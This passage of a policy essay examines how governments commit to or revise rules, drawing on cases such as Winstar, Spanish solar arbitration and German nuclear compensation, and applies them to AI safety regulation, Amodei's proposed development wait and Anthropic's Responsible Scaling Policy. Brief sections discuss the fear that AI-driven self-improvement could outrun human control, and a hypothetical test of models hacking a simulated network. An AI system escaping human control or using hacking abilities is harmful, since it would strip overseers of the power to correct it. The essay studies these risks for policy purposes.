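This reply supports protecting only some rules. A biased hiring tool harms people, but a state can notice the harm, change its law and compensate the victims. So someone who wants firm protection for rules against catastrophes could still reasonably think Colorado was right to keep its law easy to revise.

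### Large companies and voters

Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help write it and use it to hold back smaller rivals. Officials know less about AI than the companies do, so they ask the companies for advice. If Google can easily afford a $5 million yearly audit and a new competitor cannot, Google may welcome the audit. Barring anyone from weakening the audit requirement would then also protect Google's advantage.

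The FRONTIER Act solves part of this problem by exempting small companies through thresholds for revenue and spending. But a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies support a strict rule because it makes them all invest in safety. To distinguish this motive from a wish to keep out competitors, legislators could ask whether a newcomer with a different but equally safe design could meet the requirement. If it could not, the rule probably protects a particular way of building AI and should stay easy to change.

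The objection about democracy is harder to answer. If voters elect a government that promises looser AI rules, they may reasonably expect to get them. Trump promised to revoke Biden's order, and did. A defender of firm rules can reply that lobbying already weakens voters' control, since a small group of companies can get a rule changed while most voters aren't paying attention. Making a rule harder to weaken would at least force them to argue for the change in public.

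That reply justifies delay and publicity, such as a hearing and a second vote after the next election, but not rules that a clear majority cannot change even after a long public debate. An ordinary federal law may already give enough protection, because its opponents usually need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. Anyone who wants to require two-thirds of Congress to weaken a safety rule should consider whether they would accept the same requirement for lifting a ban on state AI laws.

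## Which commitments survive a change of government

Congress probably could not require a two-thirds vote to weaken an AI safety law or to lift a ban on state AI safety laws, because American courts let each legislature undo what an earlier one did. A promise can still outlast the politicians who made it, either because their successors choose to keep it or because a court makes the government pay for breaking it.

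### What one Congress can do to the next

Posner and Vermeule, who would abandon the rule against binding later legislatures, pointed out in 2002 that the Senate already gets around it. One Senate rule requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills. Another carries the Senate's rules over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them under the procedure in those rules. Together they protect the 60-vote requirement from a simple majority. But in 2013 a simple majority of senators ended the requirement for most nominations, and in 2017 another did the same for Supreme Court nominations. So even this protection lasts only as long as the majority respects it.

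Congress also uses a milder protection. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, provides that later laws can change it only expressly. A majority can still repeal the act openly, but not by accident or by adding an inconsistent sentence to a spending bill. Posner and Vermeule think this helps against interest groups, because an open repeal attracts attention. An AI safety law could contain a similar clause to make it harder for lobbyists to weaken the law unnoticed, but the clause would not stop an agency from enforcing the law weakly.

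Posner and Vermeule concede that when a legislature can't change a law, it can't use what it has learned since the law passed. They would weigh this drawback against the benefits of commitment in each case. For AI the drawback could be serious, because legislatures still lack much of the knowledge they need. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied by defending the old rule that one legislature can't bind the next, which courts still follow.

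### A promise to keep a safety rule lax

Contracts can give investors protection that an ordinary law can't. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which is unusually relevant to the AI debate because the government had promised to tolerate a lax safety rule.

In the early 1980s, high interest rates ruined hundreds of savings banks, which mostly made home loans. The federal fund that insured their depositors could not afford to close all the insolvent ones. In 1985 it had $4.55 billion, and regulators estimated that the closures would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators therefore asked healthier banks to take over the failing ones, and offered them more lenient accounting rules instead of cash.

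Suppose a failing bank owed its depositors $100 million and had loans worth only $80 million. A bank that took it over also took on the $20 million shortfall. Regulators let the acquiring bank record the shortfall as an asset called "goodwill," count it toward its required reserves, and write it off over up to 40 years. Reserves are supposed to absorb losses, but this goodwill could not absorb any.

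By 1988 the insurance fund was insolvent by more than $50 billion. Congress tightened the rules the next year, requiring savings banks to hold capital worth at least 3% of their assets and barring them from counting goodwill toward that capital by 1995. Some banks that had relied on the old accounting immediately fell short. Regulators seized two of the three banks whose cases reached the Supreme Court.

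The banks asked the Court for damages, not an exemption from the new rules, and the Court agreed that the government owed them damages. Justice David Souter's lead opinion treated the contracts as a form of insurance. Congress could change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the loss if it did. Souter accepted that such agreements "may indirectly deter needed governmental regulation by raising its costs," but answered that all regulations have costs and that Congress had shown itself willing to bear these.

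The banks found it hard to collect. They and others brought about 122 similar cases, of which about 33 were still open in 2006, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief. That was 17 years after Congress changed the rules. Another department brief describes a bank that sought up to $560 million in lost profits. The trial court awarded it $8.8 million for its costs.

Courts also read these promises narrowly, and will not find that a government gave up a basic power, such as taxation, unless the contract is unmistakably clear. Souter's example was a company claiming a refund under a tax exemption agreement. A data center owner who wants 20 years without sales tax would therefore need a contract that explicitly promises it. An ordinary tax law would give the owner much less protection, because the state can amend it.

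A state may find it harder than Congress to escape such a contract, because the Constitution's Contract Clause bars states, but not the federal government, from passing laws that impair contracts. The Supreme Court used the clause in 1810 to stop Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted.

### The three-year ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act is probably the closest precedent for a federal ban on state AI laws. Congress passed it in 1998, barring states and localities for three years from taxing internet access or taxing online purchases more heavily than similar purchases in shops. Congress extended the ban eight times, for periods of 11 days to seven years, and made it permanent in February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

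The Congress that first passed the ban did not bind later ones. The ban lapsed for about two months in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, and Congress chose to restore it each time. Congress also widened the ban in 2004, after some states began taxing fast connections over telephone lines as a telephone service. The ban continued to have enough support under three presidents from both parties. The final Senate vote was 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser.

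Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which relies on legal barriers to repeal, from functional entrenchment, which relies on politics. The ban on taxing internet access was entrenched only functionally. Internet companies liked it, and so did their customers, who paid lower bills. Most states had never taxed access, so they lost no existing revenue. By one estimate the ban could cost states and localities as much as $6.5 billion a year, but this assumes that all of them would have taxed access. Congress let the states that already had such taxes keep them until June 2020. There were 13 of these states at first, and by 2016 the seven that remained were collecting about $563 million a year.

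A ban on AI safety laws might be harder to sustain than the tax ban. If a model caused a serious accident that a state law would have prevented, voters would notice the law's absence in a way they never noticed a missing tax. Without such an accident, though, a time limit may offer less protection than it appears to. Congress attached most of the later extensions of the tax ban to must-pass spending bills, so renewing it took little debate. Anyone who supported the Obernolte-Trahan draft because it would block state laws for only three years should have expected the industry to ask for an extension in the third year.

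### Spain's solar subsidies

Spain broke its promise to investors despite a treaty meant to protect them. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Non-EU Courts on the Enforcement of Spain’s Intra-EU Arbitration Awards* describes the 2007 decree in which Spain guaranteed payments for renewable electricity. Investors built solar and wind plants, and between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut the payments. The Socialist government that had issued the decree made the first cuts, and a conservative government then made deeper ones, including a large reform in 2013.

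The cuts were close to a classic hold-up, since a finished solar plant costs little to run. Spain argued that it needed them to keep its energy market stable.

Investors who sued in Spanish courts lost in virtually every case, according to the Spanish lawyers Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Foreign investors could also take Spain to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. They brought more than 50 claims, for a total of more than €10 billion, according to Chambers and Partners' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025*. The American energy company NextEra won more than €290 million over two solar thermal projects. The arbitrators found that Spain had treated the company unfairly and had failed to protect its legitimate expectations, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*.

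Investors who won arbitration awards have often not been paid. In October 2026, companies said that Spain still had not paid 27 awards worth about €1.75 billion, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). An estimate in Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) put the debt at more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs.

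In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards, to the investor Antin, would be illegal state aid under EU law, and it ordered Spain not to pay (*Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation*, 2025). Spain's commitment to honour arbitration awards in effect contradicted its commitment to follow EU law.

Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors:

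- In Australia, the Federal Court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million for four awards, according to Chambers and Partners.
- In the United States, the Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal on June 29, 2026 (Bolsamania's *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino* (2026)). By October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)).
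- In Singapore, Spain lost an appeal over the NextEra award in October 2026.

But two days after reporting the Singapore ruling, Economía Digital reported that Spain had won a case in Belgium and recovered €75.7 million (*España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026). Spain also plans to keep fighting in the American courts, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

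The treaty neither prevented the cuts nor led later governments to reverse them. It gave some foreign investors a claim that they are still trying to collect more than a decade later. The damage to Spain's reputation seems to have been limited. Once solar panels became cheap enough to be profitable without generous subsidies, investors returned, and Spain became one of Europe's largest markets for new solar plants.

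### Germany's reactors

Germany also changed the rules for power companies, but it paid them. In 2002, after negotiating with the companies, Gerhard Schröder's government began phasing out nuclear power and gave each reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce. Angela Merkel's government reversed course in 2010 and let the reactors run longer (DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*). After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, her government reversed course again, shutting eight of Germany's 17 reactors and giving the others until 2022 at the latest (World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*).

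The companies sued in German courts, and a case also went to international arbitration, Greentech Media reported. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the government owed partial compensation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In March 2021 the two sides settled for about €2.428 billion, according to the German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

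According to Clean Energy Wire, the Swedish company Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE had been entitled to produce but could no longer generate in their own plants. The rest was for investments that companies had made because of the 2010 extension.

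That smaller part is more interesting for AI. The looser policy lasted only months, but companies spent money in reliance on it, and the government had to compensate them when it tightened the rules again. Nobody offered to pay people living near the reactors for the extra years of risk that the extension would have brought. A government that briefly loosens its AI rules could have to pay similar compensation if it gives companies rights that a court will protect.

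Germany took ten years to pay the companies, and paid less than they had first demanded, but they still did much better than most investors in Spain. The most likely explanation is that Germany's highest court ordered compensation, whereas Spanish courts rejected nearly all the claims and EU law hindered payment of the treaty awards. Foreign tribunals therefore seem to protect investors much less well than a domestic court that the government obeys.

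### Clauses that shield an investor from new laws

Investors can also ask for a stabilization clause, a contract term that protects them from later changes in the law. Such clauses are common in oil, mining and infrastructure deals, especially in countries where investors don't trust the courts or the legislature.

A "freezing" clause applies the law as it stood when the parties signed, so later rules do not bind the project. An "economic equilibrium" clause lets new rules apply but requires the government to compensate the investor for its loss, for example by reducing its taxes. The savings banks' contracts worked roughly like an economic equilibrium clause.

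The difference between freezing and equilibrium clauses matters a great deal for safety. If a new law requires a safeguard that costs $10 million a year, an AI developer with a freezing clause can leave it out, while one with an equilibrium clause has to install it at taxpayers' expense.

### Do these promises scare governments off?

Even a promise that only costs money to break may discourage a government from regulating, an effect that critics of investment treaties call regulatory chill. The effect would probably be strongest for precautionary rules. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will do 200 of damage, and a rule that costs its developer 30 would prevent it. The rule prevents 40 of damage on average, so it is worth having. But if the government must compensate the developer, a finance minister might well reject the rule, because the government pays the 30 immediately, and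 four times out of five no danger appears and the money looks wasted.

The best-known evidence concerns tobacco. In 2011 Australia passed a law requiring cigarettes to come in plain packets, and Philip Morris challenged it under an investment treaty. New Zealand, which was planning a similar law, announced in 2013 that it would wait to see how the legal challenges turned out. It passed its law in 2016, after the tribunal dismissed the claim against Australia.

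In 2009, before the dispute over its reactors, Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion from Germany over strict limits on a Hamburg coal plant's use of river water. The company dropped the claim in a settlement that included a water permit with weaker limits.

By contrast, Australia kept its tobacco law and won. Uruguay, a much smaller country, defended its tobacco rules against Philip Morris and won in 2016, though Michael Bloomberg's foundation helped pay for its lawyers. Spain kept cutting subsidies as investors filed more claims, and Germany closed its reactors knowing it might have to pay compensation.

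These examples can't show how common regulatory chill is, because officials rarely say they dropped an idea because of a possible lawsuit, and a rule that nobody proposes leaves no record. Some chill is also desirable, since a government should hesitate before imposing a rule that costs more than the harm it prevents. The threat of a claim can probably delay a new kind of rule, particularly in a country with few lawyers and a small budget, but it probably does little to stop a government with strong public support. AI safety rules are often new and precautionary, so they may be more vulnerable than most.

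### Who can sue, and what they can win

An investor with a contract or a treaty right may be able to sue for money when a government tightens a rule, but people put in danger when a government loosens one usually can't. They have no contract with the government, and the danger may not have hurt anyone yet. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a mere risk of future harm does not entitle people to damages in federal court, and the federal government is immune from most claims for damages over its policy choices. If Congress repealed an AI safety law and a model then injured someone, the victim might be able to sue the developer, but not Congress.

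But investors have this advantage only if they hold a specific right. Posner and Vermeule note that American law does not treat expectations based on an existing statute as property, so a company has no claim to compensation merely because Congress repeals or amends the statute. A developer that merely built its business under lax AI rules is in much the same position as a member of the public who relied on strict ones. Nobody had to compensate the people Colorado's original AI Act would have protected, just as nobody would have had to compensate developers if the state had made the Act stricter.

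When a government cancels a rule, the public can sometimes get it back, which is more useful than money. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies sued because they paid for injuries in crashes. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not given adequate reasons for dropping the rule, and the government issued a new version the following year. If insurers end up paying for much of the harm from AI accidents, they may have a similar reason to defend safety rules.

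Some laws forbid regulators from weakening existing rules. A federal law on household appliances bars the Energy Department from adopting an efficiency standard weaker than the existing one. In the last days of the Clinton administration, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to reduce this to 20%, and an environmental group and several states sued. In 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stronger standard, so the commitment against loosening survived a change of both government and party.

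Environmental law also lets ordinary people help enforce it. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has allowed citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it fails to do something the act requires. They can get a court order, but not damages for themselves.

All these protections bind agencies rather than Congress. In May 2025, President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled several recent appliance rules. Congress had passed the resolutions under a procedure that lets a simple majority in each house overturn a new regulation, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could use the same procedure against an AI safety rule that an agency issued late in a president's term. Biden's 2023 order on AI had even less protection, because the next president could revoke it without Congress.

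Promises against tightening do not clearly last longer than promises against loosening. Governments tightened the rules on savings banks and closed reactors despite their promises, while the air conditioner standard survived an attempt to weaken it. These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so they can't settle the matter, but they suggest that investors may get money after a rule is tightened, while the public may get a loosened rule restored but no money. A government considering tightening a rule may therefore expect to owe billions of euros, while one considering loosening a rule expects to owe nothing, even if it expects people to get hurt.

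Congress could reduce this imbalance in an AI law by copying the appliance clause and letting citizens or states sue an agency that violated it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the opposite, because officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

### Treaties and AI rules

No investment treaty claim against an AI safety rule seems to have become prominent so far, and there is little sign of a treaty written mainly to stop governments from adopting such rules. Some existing trade agreements could still limit them. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbids each country to demand access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may ask for the code in a specific investigation or inspection, so Canada could probably examine an American model after an accident,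 but it might breach the agreement if it required every developer to hand over its code before release. It is unclear whether the clause covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which would often be more informative than its code.

Trade agreements also contain promises not to deregulate. In the same agreement, the three countries promise not to weaken their environmental laws to attract trade or investment. Other governments have to enforce this promise, and they have many reasons to avoid a dispute with a trading partner. The United States brought a case under an earlier agreement over Guatemala's failure to enforce its labor laws. It lost in 2017, nine years after unions first complained, because the panel was not convinced that the failures had affected trade. A similar promise not to weaken AI safety rules would be better than nothing, but people harmed by a breach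 could not enforce it themselves.

Investment treaties generally protect foreign investors, so an American developer could not use one against its own government. It might use one against another country, even after that country has left the treaty. Spain and the EU had both left the Energy Charter Treaty by the end of June 2025. Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) discusses the treaty's "sunset clause," which protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. If a country gave AI companies the same terms in 2027 and withdrew in 2030 because the technology had proved dangerous, investors could still bring claims over its new rules until 2050.

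## Promising how the rules will change instead of freezing them

Contracts and treaties protect investors by making it expensive for a government to change its rules. A government could instead tell investors in advance what evidence will lead it to change them, and what the new rules will be. Under this evidence-dependent commitment, officials can still tighten the rules, but investors can anticipate most of the changes.

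### A price that moves with costs

Utility economics supports the same conclusion. Blackman and Zeckhauser add uncertainty to their example of a plant that costs 700 to build. Each unit of service now costs either 10 or 40 to supply, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until the plant is built. The regulator can make a binding promise before the company builds, but she has to decide what to promise.

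A single fixed price would have to be about 35.9 for the company to break even on average. If the running cost were 40, the company would lose about 4 on every unit it sold. The regulator can instead promise to cover the company's actual costs, which is roughly what most utility regulators say they do. Or she can promise to cover its costs only on average, so that it earns extra when costs are low and takes a loss when they are high.

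| Promise | Price if running cost is 10 | Price if running cost is 40 | Company's profit in each case | Consumers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 35.9 | 35.9 | +961, −961 | 2,053 |
| Cover actual costs | 18.6 | 55.9 | 0, 0 | 2,144 |
| Cover costs on average | 22.5 | 48.3 | +269, −269 | 2,169 |

Consumers do worst under the fixed price and best when the price covers costs on average. In this example, buyers are more sensitive to a markup when the price is already high, so collecting most of the plant's cost when service is cheap is less wasteful. The company accepts the risk of losing 269 because it has an equal chance of gaining 269.

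The best promise beats the second best by only about 1% here, and Blackman and Zeckhauser warn that the best one is harder to write down and check. Nobody can list everything that might happen, and if the company loses money, its investors cannot easily tell whether the regulator broke her word or costs came out high.

### Test, trigger and response

A promise to AI investors would have to cover safety requirements, because regulators do not set the price of AI models. The government would commit to a test, the result that would trigger a stricter rule, and what that rule would require.

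For example, government testers could have every new frontier model attempt the same set of break-ins on a simulated company network. If a model succeeded at more than a fifth of them without help, the developer would have to limit its hacking abilities to approved users until the testers could no longer get around the safeguards. Otherwise, the developer would have no new obligations. Developers could run the same test during training to predict whether the limit would apply.

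Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and brings in 130, or 60 if the government restricts it. With a 20% chance of restriction, the developer expects to bring in 116 and goes ahead, even though it would lose 40 if the model were restricted. It would do the same as long as it put the chance of restriction below about 43%. The government therefore has to keep both halves of the promise, including leaving the model alone when the results are reassuring.

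Blackman and Zeckhauser's warning about unlisted events applies more strongly to AI, because a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. A government would still need some emergency power for those cases. It could limit the surprise by making each order temporary and stating what would end it, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### What missed dangers and false alarms cost

In the two-period example, changeable rules are worth 18.8 if they always tighten in time. A trigger that misses a real danger with probability m lowers that value to 18.8 − 20.8m, the same as if lobbyists blocked the new rule with probability m.

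A trigger can also go off when AI is safe. Society then gets 4 from strict rules instead of 10 from lax ones. If this happens with probability f when AI is safe, the rules are worth

18.8 − 20.8m − 4.8f.

So it is worth accepting about four more percentage points of false alarms to cut misses by one percentage point. A sensitive trigger that misses 10% of dangers and raises false alarms 40% of the time is worth 14.8. A trigger that requires stronger evidence, and so misses 30% of dangers but raises false alarms only 10% of the time, is worth 12.1.

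Investors would probably prefer the second, less sensitive trigger. The sensitive one tightens the rules half the time, and in nearly two-thirds of those cases the technology is safe. The developer in the example above would not build under the sensitive trigger, but it would build under the less sensitive one, which tightens the rules only 22% of the time. The formula leaves out society's loss from projects that companies never start because they fear a false alarm. If that loss is more than 2.7, the sensitive trigger is the worse choice.

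A second test could avoid much of this conflict. Suppose the sensitive trigger imposes only a temporary restriction, and a slower, more careful test then clears every safe model within a tenth of the period. Society's loss from a false alarm falls from 6 to 0.6, and the rules are worth 16.5. The developer's expected revenue rises from 95 to about 115, so it builds. Real second tests will make mistakes too, but investors seem much more likely to accept a quick first response that does fairly little harm than a trigger that can end a project.

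### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's latest proposal has several of these features. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline" of a law broader than the one he had asked for in June. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
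- The government or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or release of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

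The assessments, tests and evaluators would supply evidence, and the thresholds would determine when that evidence triggers action. The waiting period would apply to any large advance, whatever the tests found. It would be the easiest part for an investor to plan around, since a company can put 90 days into its schedule. The power to block training would be the hardest to plan around unless the law spelled out which results justified a block.

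Amodei wants the wait because AI models increasingly help build their successors, and he fears that this process could speed up until people lose control of it. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too.

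The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the danger calls for stopping. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six of the waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay. But because the danger is hard to see in advance, any rule that tightens only on evidence of it may tighten too late.

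David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios column. Carney had already argued in September, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), that the big companies don't need to capture these regulations because they originated them.

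This charge does not apply very well to the waiting period, which would mostly slow whichever company had the strongest model and would exempt small companies. It applies better to the tests and thresholds, because a company that helped write them could favor a test its own models pass easily or a threshold that a rival would reach first. Rivals would have a reason to object, so an agency could reduce the risk by writing the tests itself and publishing drafts for them to criticize.

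Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, even though Amodei had also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Investors may not mind a slowdown they can foresee, or they may have hoped that a law would hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is close to what Sacks suspects. One morning of trading is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

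### What became of Anthropic's own triggers

Anthropic tried to bind itself with triggers long before it asked Congress to impose them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to specified capability levels and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause.

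GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's two main reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. As a result, the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

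Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, had once written a report in favor of "if-then commitments," which are much the same as evidence-dependent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast." He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if its competitors made no similar promises. But one LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

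The new policy kept some thresholds, and one soon became hard to judge. It applies when AI's contribution to research doubles the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. In August 2026 the company reported that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97.

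METR concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

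Better data did not settle the matter. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated in November that progress had roughly doubled. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Blackman and Zeckhauser's verification problem also applies here, and is harder to solve because publishing the evidence might be harmful.

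On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on expectations makes sense for safety, because benchmarks show that research has sped up only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had not noticed a past acceleration until afterward. For investors, though, a trigger that depends on a company's private forecasts is much harder to predict than one that depends on a published test.

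The timing fits Anthropic's account of its old incentives, since the company declared the threshold after removing the pause that might once have followed. This is weak evidence, because progress had also accelerated. The setting is also suggestive, since Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its share sale, where a company can be sued for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement.

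Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for closer monitoring of its own AI development, more security research and more thorough tests. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Even so, three weeks later it delayed its next model, adopted the 14-day wait, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei calls these steps experiments. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's filing as ruling out most unilateral slowdowns. Anyone who had relied on the company's written policy would have expected more restraint than it showed in 2025 and less than it showed in late 2026.

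A federal law would remove some of these problems. It would bind Anthropic's American competitors too, and Congress could not revise it as easily as a company revises a policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, four of them in the five months after the February overhaul. But the pressure not to declare a threshold met would remain, and some of it would shift to officials. An agency will want to be very sure before it makes a finding that would halt a project worth billions of dollars, and the company will hire experts to raise doubts.

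### Smaller steps instead of a single line

The pressure would be weaker if less depended on a single number. Suppose the law required a 60-day wait only once AI had sped up research by a factor of 2 or more. A company measured at 1.97 could proceed immediately, but at 2.03 it would have to wait 60 days, so it would fight hard for the lower measurement.

The law could instead let the wait grow gradually. If a is the speed-up, the wait could be

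60 × (a − 1) days.

At 1.97 the company would wait 58 days, and at 2.03 it would wait 62. Few companies would hide evidence or hire lawyers to save four days. METR's full range of estimates would still give waits from 6 to 114 days, so someone independent would have to do the measuring. But a measurement error would cause an error of similar size in the rule, which is closer to Blackman and Zeckhauser's moving price than a single threshold is.

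Gradual rules suit only some dangers. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the government should immediately stop people from using it for that, even if a slightly weaker model faced no restriction.

### Notice, exemptions and compensation

Some companies will lose money even when they could have foreseen the rule. A government can reduce the loss by giving notice, exempting existing systems or paying compensation, but these options affect the public very differently.

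Suppose an AI model earns its developer 5 a month, causes an average of 20 a month in damage to other people, and will be outdated in 24 months. The government decides to ban it.

| | Developer loses | Damage to others | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Three months' notice | 105 | 60 | 0 |
| Exemption for existing models | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| Full compensation | 0 | 0 | 120 |

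An exemption leaves the dangerous model running for the rest of its useful life, and a notice period leaves it running for three months, but compensation lets the government switch it off immediately.

Advance notice is still reasonable when the harm a rule addresses is slow or small, as with a new reporting form or a standard for records. The government could also give less notice when the danger is greater, much as Germany did when it shut some reactors at once and gave the others years to close.

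Another drawback of exempting existing models is that developers who see a rule coming will hurry to release models before it takes effect. The exemption would encourage the race that the rule was supposed to slow, and it would favor companies that already had models on the market.

Exempting buildings is much safer. A data center that is barred from running one model can run another, so a state could promise its owner stable taxes and zoning for 20 years while the federal government remained free to tighten the rules on models. The promise would protect the assets that cannot move without keeping any dangerous model in use.

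Fully compensating a developer for its losses removes its risk but, as Kaplow argued, also gives it less reason to avoid those losses. Full compensation may also be unnecessary. In Blackman and Zeckhauser's best arrangement, the developer gets no compensation for its loss in the bad case, because it earns enough in the good case to make the investment worthwhile.

A narrower promise would compensate developers only for false alarms. If a model passed the second test, its developer would recover what it lost during the temporary restriction. In the earlier example, with the sensitive trigger, a false alarm costs the developer 7 and happens 32% of the time, so the payments would average about 2.2 per model. The agency might hesitate to raise the alarm if it had to pay this out of its own budget, so it would be better for the money to come from a fund that all frontier developers pay into.
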